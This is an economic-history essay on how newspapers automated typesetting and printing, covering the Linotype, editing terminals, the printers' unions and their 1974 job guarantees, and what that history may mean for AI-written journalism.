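# Lessons from the automation of newspaper production for AI-written journalism

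## How is a newspaper made, and which parts have machines taken over?

To make a newspaper, people find out facts, write them up, edit the text, arrange it into pages, print thousands of copies and deliver them to readers, usually all within a day. Since the early nineteenth century, publishers have handed these steps to machines one at a time, roughly in reverse order. Printing went first, then composition (turning a written text into type or film from which a page can be printed), then page layout, and since the 2010s some of the writing. The newest machine is generative AI, a kind of model that produces new text from instructions and source material. Its effects on newspapers are still unsettled, but the effects of the earlier machines are mostly known and give some idea of what to expect when a machine takes over a step.

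### One story in 1880, 1970 and today

The table shows who did each step at a large American daily.

| Step | 1880 | 1970 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Reporter | Reporter, wire-service correspondent | Reporter, wire-service correspondent |
| Writing | Reporter, by hand | Reporter, on a typewriter | Reporter, on a computer; software for some routine stories |
| Editing | Editor, on paper | Wire editor and copy editors, on paper | Editor, on a screen |
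| Composition | Compositor, by hand | Linotype operator | Software |
| Page assembly | Compositor | Compositor | Editor or designer, on a screen |
| Platemaking | Stereotyper | Stereotyper | Technician with a laser platemaker |
| Printing | Pressmen | Pressmen | Press crew, often at a plant that serves several papers |
| Delivery | Carriers, newsboys, post | Truck drivers, newsboys | Carriers and post; website and app |

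To set a 500-word story on a city council vote in 1880, a compositor (a skilled typesetter, also called a printer) picked metal letters one by one from a case, lined them up in a hand-held tray and added spaces until every line was the same width. A typical compositor set 700 ems an hour, an em being a unit of type area (Wright 2026, *Twilight of the Velocipede*). That is about 260 words, so the story took one person nearly two hours. At a large paper, a stereotyper then pressed papier-mâché against the finished page of type to make a mould, bent the mould into a half-cylinder and cast a curved metal plate from it for the rotary press. Small papers printed from the type itself. At both, somebody had to put every letter back in its case after the print run.

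Composition was the slow part because presses had already become fast. In 1896, when both hand and rotary presses were in use, printing and folding 10,000 copies of a four-page paper took 250 hours of labour on hand presses and about three on rotary ones, according to *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (Kjaer, 1929), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The composing room of a four-page daily needed about 40 people, 16 of whom spent about seven hours setting type. The New York Tribune employed nearly a hundred compositors, and according to Wright, their wages were comparable to what the paper spent on gathering news.

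By 1970 the council story went to an operator at a Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast a whole line of type in metal. Each key released a mould for one letter, and when the line was full the machine shot molten lead into the moulds. Compositors arranged the lines into a page on a table, and from there the work went much as it had in 1880, on a larger scale. A big metropolitan paper cast about 1,600 heavy plates for each day's publication, according to *The Information Machines* (Bagdikian, 1971), which drew on a RAND Corporation project that observed eight newspapers. The whole process took seven to ten hours. By then about a quarter of dailies, all of them smaller, had moved to offset printing, which uses a photograph of the page and so doesn't need metal type.

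Stories from out of town arrived by teletype at about 45 words a minute. An editor threw away four out of every five, spending one or two seconds reading each reject. Machines affected this selection only by setting its pace.

Today the reporter types the council story once. An editor revises it on a screen, writes the headline and places the story on a digital page, while software sets the type. A laser then burns the image of the page onto a thin metal plate. Delivering the story to a phone requires no plate, press or truck.

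### The sequence of machines

- **1886, the Linotype.** Whitelaw Reid, the Tribune's publisher, staged the machine's first public demonstration in the paper's composing room on 3 July. It cast 4.9 lines a minute, by Bagdikian's figures, against one line a minute by hand.
- **1932 to the 1960s, punched tape and computer typesetting.** Operators first typed onto paper tape, which drove the Linotype without pauses, and from 1960 computers decided where to end lines and hyphenate words. Photographic machines then dispensed with metal, and speeds went from 14 lines a minute in 1960 to 1,800 in 1966.
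- **1970s, editing terminals.** Reporters and editors began to write and correct stories on screens linked to the typesetting computer. The New York Times newsroom converted fully on 3 July 1978, ninety-two years to the day after the Linotype demonstration, when American newspaper offices already had more than 10,000 terminals, as Rupp recounts.
- **1970s to 1990s, pagination.** Editors and designers began to lay out whole pages on a screen, so that nobody had to assemble them by hand. In 1977 the Los Angeles Times could do this only for its classified advertisements, according to Fleischman (1977), in *The L.A. Times*, and news pages followed later.
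- **2010s, template-written stories.** In 2014 the Associated Press began to use software that turned company earnings figures into short articles. The software puts data into sentences that people wrote in advance.
- **2020s, generative AI.** Newsrooms took up these models widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compose new sentences from whatever notes, documents or instructions a person supplies.

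In the 2010s, machines began writing news stories from templates. Every earlier machine had only changed the form of words that a person had written. Some made small decisions, such as where to hyphenate, but they left the sentences the same.

The boundary between automating newspaper production and automating writing is less sharp than the dates suggest, as an example from Fleischman shows. The Los Angeles Times printed a daily table of temperatures around the world. A compositor originally set it on a Linotype; later a typist punched it onto tape; by 1977 a typist was retyping it in a typeface that a scanner could read. The paper was then planning a system that would store the list of cities and the layout, so that a news clerk would only have to enter the day's numbers at a terminal. Replacing the clerk with a data feed and the stored table with stock sentences would produce a story written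 from a template.

Newspaper staff in 1880 did not write everything they printed, either. Editors copied freely from one another, often without credit, at a time when copyright law hardly covered news. Columbia Journalism Review's *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future* (2026) likens AI systems to the "exchange editors" who compiled stories from other papers' clippings. The comparison is fair for the raw material, but an exchange editor also read the clippings and chose among them. A newspaper that uses generative AI has to decide who will do that work.

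### Jobs, ownership, bargaining power and quality

Those are the four outcomes by which to compare the machines, and each turns on some feature of the newspaper business.

The number of workers employed in a task equals the task's output divided by output per worker. If 40 compositors set 40 pages a day and a machine doubles what each can set, the publisher needs only 20 compositors for the same paper, but still needs all 40 if the paper grows to 80 pages. According to Kjaer's figures, one large morning paper increased its output of printed four-page sections by 149.6 per cent between 1916 and 1926, while its output per hour of labour rose by 29.5 per cent. Because output grew faster than productivity, hours worked rose by 92.7 per cent (2.496 divided by 1.295 is 1.927).

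Whether output grows enough depends on demand. The economist James Bessen sets out the condition in a short model: Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes A for output per worker and w for the wage, and assumes that competition pushes the price down to the cost of labour, so that p = w/A. If customers buy the quantity D(p) at that price, employment is

L = D(p) / A.

If productivity, A, rises by one per cent, the price falls by one per cent and the quantity bought rises by ε per cent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Employment changes by about ε − 1 per cent, so jobs grow if the elasticity is above one, shrink if it is below one and hold steady if it is exactly one. If productivity doubles and the elasticity stays at 0.5, output rises by 41 per cent and employment falls by 29 per cent. If the elasticity stays at 2, output quadruples and employment doubles.

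The elasticity can also change over time. When a product is expensive, a price cut creates many new uses for it, but once people have most of what they want, a further cut creates few. Bessen notes that in American cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Production jobs in the industry later fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although trade accounts for some of that loss.

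Newspapers fit this model imperfectly. The publisher buys the typesetting and may keep part of the saving as profit. If only half of the saving reaches the price, the elasticity has to be two, instead of one, for the number of jobs to stay the same. The model also assumes that machines help a worker do more of a task. Where a machine removes the task, higher demand can't preserve the jobs. Editing terminals removed the compositor's task by sending the reporter's own keystrokes to the typesetter, so printing more pages would not require more compositors.

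First-copy cost is the cost of producing an edition before any copy is distributed, and it does not depend on how many people read it. By Kjaer's averages, the labour for a four-page paper in 1926 cost $215.04 for composition and $11.36 for plates, plus $2.76 for every 10,000 copies printed. At those rates, a paper that sold 10,000 copies paid about 2.3 cents per copy for this labour, and one that sold 500,000 paid less than a tenth of a cent. Reporters' and editors' pay is also part of first-copy cost, since a council story costs the same to report for one reader as for a million.

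Selling more copies therefore made no extra work for compositors. Their work could grow only with more pages, editions or newspapers. One typical paper in Kjaer's study went from 12 pages a day in 1896 to 36 in 1926. The same will hold for journalists, whose jobs depend on how much news a publisher wants to produce and only indirectly on how many people read it.

First-copy cost also affects ownership, because owners with more readers pay less of it per reader. A machine that cuts this cost should help small papers survive, provided they can afford the machine. In 1977 the Los Angeles Times expected to pay at least $4 million for its editing system, which few small papers could have matched. So whether automation helps small papers or large ones depends a good deal on the price of the equipment.

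The unions' bargaining power rested on two things. The first was jurisdiction, a union's recognised claim that a kind of work belongs to its members. When the printers' union, later the International Typographical Union (ITU), was founded in 1852, it claimed "all branches of the printing and kindred trades", according to The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003). Shortly before 1900, the pressmen, stereotypers and other crafts began to break away, and the ITU gave up its claim to their work. It kept the composing room, which at most major newspapers employed about as many people as all the other production crafts together.

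Union contracts specified which work belonged to members. One in Nashville for 1972 to 1975, at issue in *Newspaper Printing Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, defined the union's jurisdiction as including "all composing room work". Such wording protects members well when a new machine arrives in the composing room, but much less when the machine moves the work somewhere else. New equipment could also make it unclear which craft a job belonged to. After the Niagara Falls Gazette decided in 1968 to replace metal type with photographic typesetting, the stereotypers', pressmen's and printers' unions all became parties to the dispute in *Intl Stereotypers and Electrotypers Local No. 25*.

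The other source of power was that a daily paper is perishable. Readers buy it for the latest news and advertisements for current sales. The next day's edition supersedes both, leaving an unsold copy worth no more than waste paper. Unlike a carmaker, a newspaper publisher cannot build up stock before a strike or catch up after it. Each issue must be produced in at most 24 hours, or 12 where the same plant puts out a morning and an evening edition. Most evening papers in Bagdikian's time assumed that they lost readers to dinner and television if delivery slipped past 5:30 p.m. Workers who could not be replaced at short notice could therefore destroy a day's revenue by stopping for part of a day. Morton (1995), in *Just One Strike and You Could Be Out*, recalled that 30 or 40 newspaper strikes a year had once been not unusual.

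Quality is harder to measure, but parts of it, such as errors and the freshness of the news, can be counted. Machines affected both long before software wrote news stories. Locke, who helped to run the Los Angeles Times's move to computers, writes in *Telecommunication in the News Industry* that retyping stories for the typesetter introduced mistakes that cost the paper thousands of dollars in proofreading and corrections. Because the composing room needed a steady supply of copy from early morning, editors filled the paper before the day's news was in. A 1961 study of 23 Wisconsin afternoon dailies, which Bagdikian cites, found that they used 49 per cent of the Associated Press stories that arrived before 8 a.m. and 13 per cent of those that arrived after 11:30.

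## Why did computers eliminate the typesetter's trade?

Reporters typed their stories, and until the 1970s someone in the composing room typed each one again to set it. The machines of the previous forty years had made typesetting faster and had taken most of the skill out of it, but someone still had to retype each story. Once newspapers could store what the reporter had typed and send it straight to the typesetting machine, nobody needed to retype it.

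### From the Linotype to the reporter's keyboard

A Linotype operator typed the text and decided, at the end of every line, whether the next word would fit and, if not, whether and where to hyphenate it. Over four decades, newspapers separated these tasks and gave each to a lower-paid worker or a machine.

Punched tape, introduced in 1932, separated typing from casting metal type. An operator who stopped to decipher a reporter's handwriting now held up a simple tape punch instead of an expensive Linotype. The gain in speed was small, from 4.9 to 5.6 lines a minute. But the person at the punch didn't handle metal, so a publisher could give the work to a typist. The typist still had to judge where lines ended. Computers began to do this in 1960, and from then on the job required little more than fast typing.

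Photographic typesetting came next. The new machines projected an image of each letter onto light-sensitive paper, so compositors received strips of paper instead of metal lines. They trimmed the strips and pasted them onto a sheet the size of the page. According to *The Adoption of Offset Presses in the Daily Newspaper Industry* (Genesove, 1999), many papers, especially large ones, switched to photographic typesetting while they still printed on their old presses.

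Bagdikian describes a big-city afternoon paper that printed about 40,000 words of regional and national news a day, or about 10,000 lines at four words to the line. The table shows how long each machine alone would have taken to set them, calculated from Bagdikian's speeds.

| System | Machine time for 40,000 words | Who typed the text for setting | What else compositors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype, 1886 | 34 hours | Linotype operator | Assembled pages in metal |
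| Punched tape, 1932 | 30 hours | Tape operator | Assembled pages in metal |
| Computer line-breaking, 1960 | 12 hours | Typist | Assembled pages in metal |
| Photographic setting, 1964 to 1966 | 2 hours, later 6 minutes | Typist | Pasted up pages on paper |
| Editing terminals, 1970s | A few minutes | Reporter | Pasted up pages on paper |
| Pagination, late 1970s to 1990s | A few minutes | Reporter | Nothing |

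People typed no faster in 1966 than in 1960. At 50 words a minute, a typist needs more than 13 hours to type 40,000 words, whether the machine then sets them in 12 hours or six minutes. So by the late 1960s, almost all the labour left in setting text was typing, and a reporter or wire-service correspondent had already typed the text once.

Editing terminals let newspapers keep that first version, with whatever corrections an editor made on the screen.

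A small change to Bessen's model makes the difference from the Linotype clear. In that model, employment in a task is output divided by output per worker, or D / A. Let k be the share of the text that someone has to retype for the typesetter. The number of people who do the retyping is then

L = kD / A.

The Linotype made operators faster, but they still had to type all of a newspaper's text. A paper that doubled its pages therefore needed twice as many operators, and enough growth could make up for any gain in speed. Editing terminals reduced the share of text that operators had to type. If nine-tenths of the text came from terminals, the paper would have to set ten times as much text to employ as many operators as before. If all of it did, no amount of growth would preserve their jobs.

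In practice k stayed a little above zero, because some copy still arrived on paper. American newspapers still employed 2,780 word processors and typists in 1999, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*.

Compositors also kept the job of assembling pages for some years. *Cold Type* (Hochwald, 1988), a study of New York newspaper workers, describes a visit to the New York Times composing room in July 1978, when the paper was giving up its Linotypes. The printers, who had served six-year apprenticeships, had just taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, taught, they said with some scorn, by "typists". The room had become quiet, clean and air-conditioned, though one printer said of the air conditioning, "it's not for us, it's for the machines". Pasting up a page still took a good eye and some judgement,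 but the printers knew that pagination, the assembly of whole pages on a computer, would take that work away too.

Pagination helped publishers less than the terminals had. In *The history and development of newspaper electronic pagination systems*, Beyrouti (1990) surveyed newspapers that used it and found that they thought it far better than metal type but not necessarily much cheaper or faster than paste-up. Beyrouti suggests that this was because the early systems had trouble combining pictures with text. Another, simpler reason may be that pagination partly just moved page assembly to different people, whereas the terminals had removed nearly all of the retyping. Someone still had to decide where each story went and make it fit, and with pagination an editor did that job.

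### How many compositors lost their work

The Washington Post had about 1,000 printers in 1974, for roughly 700 regular positions. About 800 remained after the first round of buyouts, and about 500 remained in October 1980, when the paper printed its last page of Linotype-set text. According to The American Postal Worker, all of them had moved to cutting and pasting by then. The last printers took severance after their contract expired in late 2000.

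The Boston Globe's composing room shrank from 500 people in the early 1970s to 140 in 1999. The New York Times ran 160 Linotypes until the summer of 1978, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The Times's 1974 contract had effectively guaranteed the jobs of 810 printers.

Because guarantees of this kind kept publishers from freely dismissing people, staff numbers fell much more slowly than the technology allowed. Genesove thought much of the Globe's remaining composing-room staff was surplus, and Hochwald found the Times already had more printers than it had work for.

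No single set of national figures covers the whole period. The Census Bureau counted 193,000 compositors and typesetters across all industries in 1960 and 163,000 in 1970, a fall of 16 per cent in a decade when the speed of the best machines rose more than a hundredfold. These figures are consistent with the argument that speed alone did the trade little harm as long as someone had to retype the text. They don't prove it, because most newspapers had not yet bought the fast machines. Bagdikian reports that a large paper might have more than $25 million invested in its old equipment, and union opposition left computers that two New York papers had bought in 1964 idle in their basements.

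The steep fall came later. Membership of the printers' union, the ITU, dropped from about 120,000 in the late 1960s to 45,000 in 1986. Membership is only a rough guide to employment, and many members worked outside newspapers. For newspapers alone, the best comparison is with the newsroom. For nearly a century, according to The American Postal Worker, a typical daily had about as many Linotype operators and compositors as reporters and editors. In 1999 American newspapers employed 69,890 reporters and editors, 15,860 prepress workers (who prepared pages for the press) and 7,380 desktop publishers (who laid out pages on computers). Together the last two groups were a third the size of the newsroom, and some of these workers did platemaking, which had never been compositors' work.

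Compositors' pay had fallen behind as well. Genesove mentions the high union wages that had made them an attractive target for savings, but in 1999 the median prepress worker at a newspaper earned $11.78 an hour, less than the median reporter ($12.55) or press operator ($14.52).

### Why the Linotype had not done the same

The Linotype set type about five times as fast as a person could by hand, but it did not end the compositors' trade, because newspapers used the extra speed to print more pages and many new dailies opened. Computers did end it. Some kinds of demand for newspapers had stopped growing by the 1970s, but the kind that mattered most to compositors was still growing, so weak demand doesn't fully explain the difference.

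Compositors' work depended on the number of pages, which kept growing even though sales of copies had slowed. Daily circulation rose by only 5 per cent between 1958 and 1967, but Bagdikian reports that the average daily paper went from 22 pages after the Second World War to 50 in 1965, or about 4 per cent growth a year. The typical paper in Kjaer's study grew slightly more slowly, tripling in size between 1896 and 1926.

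The difference was in the number of newspapers. The United States had 850 dailies in 1880 and 2,202 in 1910, and each new one needed a composing room. Between 1945 and 1968 the number barely changed, from 1,744 to 1,749. So total demand for typesetting probably grew more slowly in those years than in the Linotype's early decades, but it was still growing.

Other figures also make it hard to blame weak demand, because they show that compositors lost their trade while their employers were doing well. Between 1960 and 1970, as the number of compositors fell, the census count of pressmen and plate printers rose from 85,000 to 160,000. Even allowing for some inconsistency in how the census classified printing jobs, printing was not in decline. Hochwald writes that newspapers were the country's largest industry in 1981, ahead of steel and cars. Newspaper publishers employed nearly 458,000 people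 in June 1990, according to infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016). The FRED Blog's *Another industry disrupted by the Internet* shows that publishing jobs began to fall steadily only around 2000.

Skill is a better explanation, at least for part of what happened. The Linotype still needed someone who understood composition, so a hand compositor who learned to use it had an advantage over an outsider. By the 1960s that knowledge was in the software. Hochwald treats the printers as a classic case of "deskilling", Harry Braverman's term in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) for the way craft workers lose their specialised knowledge and control over how they work. The new systems created some technical jobs, but most of the new jobs were clerical, with few prospects, and employers considered such jobs women's work.

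The typesetter's job disappeared because terminals made it unnecessary to retype every story. Deskilling explains why the remaining work paid less and why printers had no special claim to it, but not why so little work remained. If newspapers had gone on retyping every story, a deskilled composing room would have been full of typists, and it would have grown with the number of pages.

Braverman's followers argue that employers choose machines partly to gain control over their workers, and Hochwald writes that the new technology played a crucial part in management's efforts to weaken the newspaper unions. That may well be right, but publishers would have wanted to automate just to save money. They were paying for the same text to be typed twice, and Genesove cites a 1960 account that describes the composing room as likely to be a newspaper's most expensive department.

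### Where the work and the savings went

Editors took over some of the compositors' work. They now typed the corrections, made the headlines fit and, with pagination, built the page. Much of this work fell to the copy desk, the group of editors who check stories and write headlines. These editors also had fewer proofreaders to catch mistakes, as the whole industry employed only 3,090 by 1999. The section on quality discusses whether these changes left editors with less time for editing.

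Newsrooms grew as composing rooms emptied. The American Society of Newspaper Editors, which began an annual census of newsrooms in 1978, estimated that daily papers employed about 43,000 journalists that year and nearly 57,000 in 1990, a rise of about a third. Automating one part of a newspaper therefore does not necessarily shrink the rest. But some of the people counted as additional journalists were doing production work, and their number cannot be determined from the totals.

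It is harder to say whether the savings on typesetting paid for the new journalists. Publishers had no reason to track how they used each dollar saved, and several groups had a claim on the money before the newsroom did.

Printers received part of the savings from the new typesetting systems. Dertouzos and Quinn (1985), in *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets*, studied how daily newspapers introduced these systems and found that displaced workers with long-term contracts were likely to receive some kind of compensation. While a newspaper kept surplus printers on its payroll, it paid for the new machines but got only part of the savings.

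Publishers also spent some of the money they saved in the composing room on offset presses, because these printed better pictures, which advertisers liked. In 1972 an offset press for a paper that sold between 50,000 and 100,000 copies cost about $1.2 million, or roughly a tenth of a year's revenue. Offset printing wasted more paper and used more expensive ink, which added about 10 per cent to spending on those materials.

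Owners were in a good position to keep as much of the remainder as they wanted. In Bessen's model, competition forces a business to pass its savings on to customers, but most newspapers had no competitor. By Bagdikian's figures, 1,500 American cities had a daily paper in 1968, and only 3 per cent of them had competing papers. A publisher without a competitor could spend the savings on reporting, and some presumably did, but it wouldn't lose readers to a rival if it didn't.

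The growth of newsrooms is only weak evidence against this. Advertising had been expanding for decades, and a paper with more advertisements had more money to hire reporters and more space for them to fill. By 1965, before many papers had saved anything on typesetting, the average daily already had about nine more pages of news and features than after the war. Publishers could have hired the journalists of the 1980s out of advertising revenue alone. The most likely explanation is that owners kept most of the savings left after printers and equipment suppliers had taken their share, and that newsrooms grew mainly because the business grew.

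That growth ended before anyone could see what publishers would do with the full saving. The Washington Post stopped paying its last printers shortly after 2000, just as newspaper employment began its long decline.

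## What did the printers win by bargaining, and why did their power end?

In 1974 the Washington Post promised to keep printers on its payroll, and in exchange they let it computerise the composing room. Because of that promise, it kept printers on the payroll for twenty years after it set its last page on a Linotype. New York's printers made a similar bargain the same year, after more than a decade of disputes over the new machines. The publishers paid even though one publisher had already shown that it could bring out a newspaper without printers.

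### Why publishers had to bargain

Printers could destroy a day's revenue by stopping work, but this gave them lasting power only if nobody else could replace them. In New York, Local 6 of the ITU, known as "Big Six", prevented replacement by controlling the city's composing rooms. According to *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021), foremen belonged to the union, and a printer with a steady job, called a "situation", could hire a substitute whenever he liked. Seniority determined who did which task, and strict rules separated printers' work from that of the other newspaper unions.

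The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed the closed shop, a workplace that hires only union members. The ITU went on operating one, according to MaCurdy and Pencavel's *Testing Between Competing Models of Wage and Employment Determination in Unionized Markets* (1984). Its members also stuck together. They did much the same job and saw one another socially, and the union gave them a training centre, a retirement home, pensions and burial expenses. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) counts 335 strikes and lockouts involving the ITU between 1945 and 1961.

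Printers could use their bargaining power to win high wages because most publishers had plenty of money. Few publishers faced a local competitor. In MaCurdy and Pencavel's figures for thirteen small towns and cities between 1945 and 1973, printers earned an average of $2.99 an hour in 1967 dollars, 60 cents (25 per cent) more than production workers in durable-goods factories.

New York was an exception, with seven competing dailies in 1962, some of them weak. A publisher risked having higher costs than its rivals if it gave in to the union, or losing readers to them if it held out. The publishers therefore bargained as a group and closed their papers together when the union struck any of them.

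### Bogus type and the price of a job

Advertisers often had an advertisement set once, at an outside shop, and sent the finished type to several newspapers, which could print from it immediately. Under the ITU's rules, however, a newspaper's own compositors had the right to set the same advertisement again, just to be paid for it. Printers called the duplicate type "bogus" and melted it down afterwards.

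The rule protected jobs because a publisher that had to pay for setting an advertisement, even when the type arrived ready-made, saved nothing by sending the work to a cheaper shop. In the previous section's model, k is the share of the paper that its own compositors had to set, and bogus kept k from falling.

Vanity Fair puts the cost of resetting outside type, known as "bogus," at $1.2 million a year for the New York publishers, including stock-market tables. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes compositors melting the type down as soon as they had set it. Small papers seem to have wasted less effort. MaCurdy and Pencavel write that bogus copy there waited on a "hook" until the composing room had time for it, and was rarely set. Local rules let it hang for one, three or six months before it was destroyed. Sometimes the union agreed to clear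 the hook in return for a few cents more on the hourly wage.

So the union could sell its members' right to do useless work. The lifetime jobs that printers later held in computerised composing rooms were a much larger right of the same kind.

Economists have often assumed that a union bargains over the wage and the employer then decides how many people to hire, so it has no reason to keep anyone it doesn't need. MaCurdy and Pencavel compared this model with one in which the two sides bargain over wages and jobs together, and the employer takes on more workers than it would choose at the agreed wage. The figures from the thirteen towns clearly contradicted the first model and were broadly consistent with the second. They can't prove the second, since other kinds of bargaining might produce similar figures. If the second model is right, the surplus printers were part of the deal from the start,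 and bogus was one way of giving them work.

How much did printers care about jobs, compared with pay? Dertouzos and Pencavel (1980), in *Wage and Employment Determinants under Trade Unionism*, tested two simple answers. With w for the wage, L for the number of jobs and a for the wage that printers could earn elsewhere, the union might try to maximise its members' total pay, wL, or their total gain from being printers, (w − a)L. Neither explained the ITU's behaviour as well as a more general formula, which can be written as

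U = (w − w₀)^α (L − L₀)^β.

Here w₀ and L₀ are the lowest wage and the fewest jobs that the union will tolerate, and α and β measure how much it cares about raising each above that minimum. At the Cincinnati Post, the union gave more weight to jobs than to wages. The weights were quite different in other cities.

MaCurdy and Pencavel estimated that a local would accept the loss of one job in return for a rise of only one to six cents an hour, again in 1967 dollars, and inferred that it valued wages highly. The average local in their sample had about 37 members, so the rise was worth between 36 cents and $2.16 an hour in total to the 36 who remained. A printer who moved to a factory lost about 60 cents an hour. On these rough averages, the members could have valued a colleague's job at more than the colleague would have lost by leaving it. This finding is therefore closer to the previous one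 than it seems, and neither suggests that the union would give up jobs for little in return.

### New York from 1962 to 1965

The fight in New York began over punched tape. The Associated Press and United Press International could supply stock-market tables on tape that drove a typesetting machine directly, so nobody at the newspaper would have to type them. Editing terminals later removed this step for the whole paper. Publishers wanted to use the tape, but Bertram Powers, who became president of Big Six in 1961, wanted to protect his members' jobs.

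At two in the morning on 8 December 1962, Powers called a strike against the four papers he thought could afford one: the Times, the Daily News, the Journal-American and the World-Telegram & Sun. Within hours, the publishers of the Mirror, the Post, the Long Island Star-Journal and the Herald Tribune had closed their papers too and locked out their staff. The stoppage lasted 114 days and involved about 17,000 employees.

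Both sides had prepared for a long strike. All the papers except the Daily News had strike insurance. ITU members across the country voted by 62,913 to 21,869 to give 3 per cent of their earnings to the strike fund, which let the New York printers draw generous benefits. The publishers split first, when Dorothy Schiff, who owned the Post, left their association and resumed publication on 4 March, almost four weeks before the others.

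The printers gained little money by striking. The publishers had offered a weekly rise of $9.20, Powers had come down to $38 by the deadline, and they settled on $12.63, which was $3.43 more than the offer. Even a printer earning $100 a week would have needed nine years of that extra $3.43 to make up sixteen weeks of lost wages, before counting strike benefits, which covered part of the loss. The more valuable gains concerned the machines. The table lists them, along with what the union won in 1965 and 1974.

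| Year | What the printers won | What the publishers won |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | A rise of $12.63 a week; a slightly shorter week; no layoffs because of tape; a share of the savings from it | The right to use tape, within strict limits |
| 1965 | A veto over new automatic equipment; at the Times, a promise to cut printers' jobs only as people left or retired | Continued publication |
| 1974 | Guaranteed jobs; six months' paid leave; a bonus for retiring | Unlimited automation; an end to old work rules; freedom to let the workforce shrink |

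In 1965 the New York Post tried to install a computer to speed up typesetting. According to Time's *Unions*, the printers' union, Big Six, demanded half of the wage savings, and the Post's publisher, Dorothy Schiff, got rid of the machine, saying the paper could not afford to pay.

A union's claim to half of the wage savings can stop a publisher from buying a machine that would benefit both sides. Suppose a computer saves $100,000 a year in wages and costs $60,000 a year to finance and run. Without the union's claim, the paper gains $40,000. If it has to hand over $50,000, it loses $10,000 and does better without the computer. If the union claimed half of the savings left after the computer's costs, the paper would gain $20,000. The Post's actual figures aren't known, so Schiff may have had other reasons, but the printers ended up with no savings to share, which shows why sharing the savings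 proved a poor way to settle the matter.

### The bargain of 1974

In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice from the Daily News to get into a printing trade show and inspect a new photographic typesetting machine. When he asked a salesman whether the machine was worthwhile, the salesman said it could make union printers irrelevant.

Eight months later, the printers stopped work at the Daily News and the managers brought out the paper without them. Vanity Fair calls the stoppage a strike, while Freeman describes a slowdown followed by an eighteen-day lockout, but both report that the News could print its two million copies a day with no printers in the building. The other newspaper unions were too divided to prevent it. The stoppage made it clear to everyone that the printers had lost the main source of their power.

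Big Six then won the best guarantee in its history. Its new eleven-year contract with the Times and the News promised lifetime employment to all their regular printers and full-time substitutes, 1,785 people according to History of Information. Each could take six months off on full pay, and those who agreed to retire received $2,500. The publishers refused to shorten the work week because they feared that the other unions would want the same. Members voted with white or black marbles and approved the contract 1,009 to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

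This settlement, which Vanity Fair compares to a rabbit pulled out of a hat, has more ordinary explanations. The publishers could now survive a strike, but they still had no right to install whatever they wanted. The union had held a veto over new equipment since 1965, and publishers who wanted to end it quickly had to offer the union something in return. The guarantee was also less of a concession than it seems, at least at the Times. Time's *Newspapers* reports that by 1965 the paper had already promised the ITU that no printer would lose a job except by quitting or retiring. The Times gave up little by extending that promise, and in return it could empty its composing room as fast as people chose to leave.

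Managers might also have found it much harder to produce a newspaper for eleven years than for eighteen days, especially if the pressmen or drivers had changed their minds about supporting the printers. This is conjecture, but a union can keep some bargaining power after its strike threat weakens if it has already used that threat to win contractual rights.

The Washington Post printers' first contract with a lifetime guarantee ran for six years. According to The American Postal Worker, the contract "recognized the inevitable disappearance of their craft". After the first round of buyouts, the Post offered another round every two or three years.

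### When do displaced workers get paid?

Dertouzos and Quinn found that displaced printers with long-term contracts usually received some compensation, which suggests that New York was not a special case, even though it had an unusually militant local and a gifted negotiator. Differences between unions, companies and markets, such as how the workers organised or whether they faced a powerful conglomerate, could affect only the form of compensation, not whether workers received it.

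A simple example shows why an employer might pay people to accept a machine. Suppose a printer earns $300 a week and could earn $200 in another job. A machine that makes this printer unnecessary costs the publisher $50 a week. By letting the printer go, the publisher saves $250, and the printer loses $100. Any weekly payment between $100 and $250 leaves both of them better off than if the printer had stayed and the machine had never arrived. In general, a deal is possible whenever

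s > w − a,

where s is what the publisher saves after paying for the machine, w is the printer's wage and a is the wage available elsewhere.

The inequality shows only that there is enough money for a deal, not that the publisher has to share any of it. A publisher who is free to dismiss the printer can keep the whole $250. The long-term contract matters because it gives the printer a right that the publisher has to buy.

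The example also explains why guarantees led to buyouts. A publisher that keeps a surplus printer at $300 a week, and pays for the machine as well, saves nothing until the printer leaves, so it should be willing to pay for an early departure. According to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a Detroit contract reached after a long newspaper strike officially ended in 1997 offered about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees $70,000 each to retire early. It also offered them free health cover for five years or until they turned 70, whichever came first.

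Other New York unions got different kinds of compensation, as Freeman recounts. When shipping containers reached the docks, longshoremen won a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year whether or not there was work, funded by a levy on cargo. Elevator operators, who were losing their jobs to push-button elevators, had less success. Their union won some severance pay, pensions and retraining but couldn't slow the job losses.

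Dertouzos and Quinn suggest that workers have few incentives to resist new technology, because employers consider their welfare when introducing it. The New York printers had reason to doubt this. They had resisted for more than ten years, and the rights they sold in 1974 were largely the product of that resistance. The claim is more plausible if it means that printers who already held secure contracts did not need to keep fighting a new machine, because they could demand payment for accepting it.

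### Printers against journalists

The journalists' union, the Newspaper Guild (now the NewsGuild), had reason to worry about how hard the printers bargained. If a newspaper closed, its printers could look for work in commercial printing, where Big Six had contracts with 600 shops in the city, but its reporters had no similar alternative. In the example above, printers had a higher a, so they could take greater risks with a newspaper's survival.

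The two unions were also unequal. In 1965 the ITU had about 120,000 members and the Guild had 30,000. The Guild's members ranged from editorial writers to janitors and had little to do with one another. Elmer Brown, the ITU's president, said, "The Guild cannot close a single newspaper by striking alone." Each union helped defeat the other's strikes. Guild members crossed the printers' picket lines at three Toronto papers, and in return printers crossed the Guild's lines at two papers in Albany. During a Guild strike at the Baltimore Sun, Brown ordered the printers back to work.

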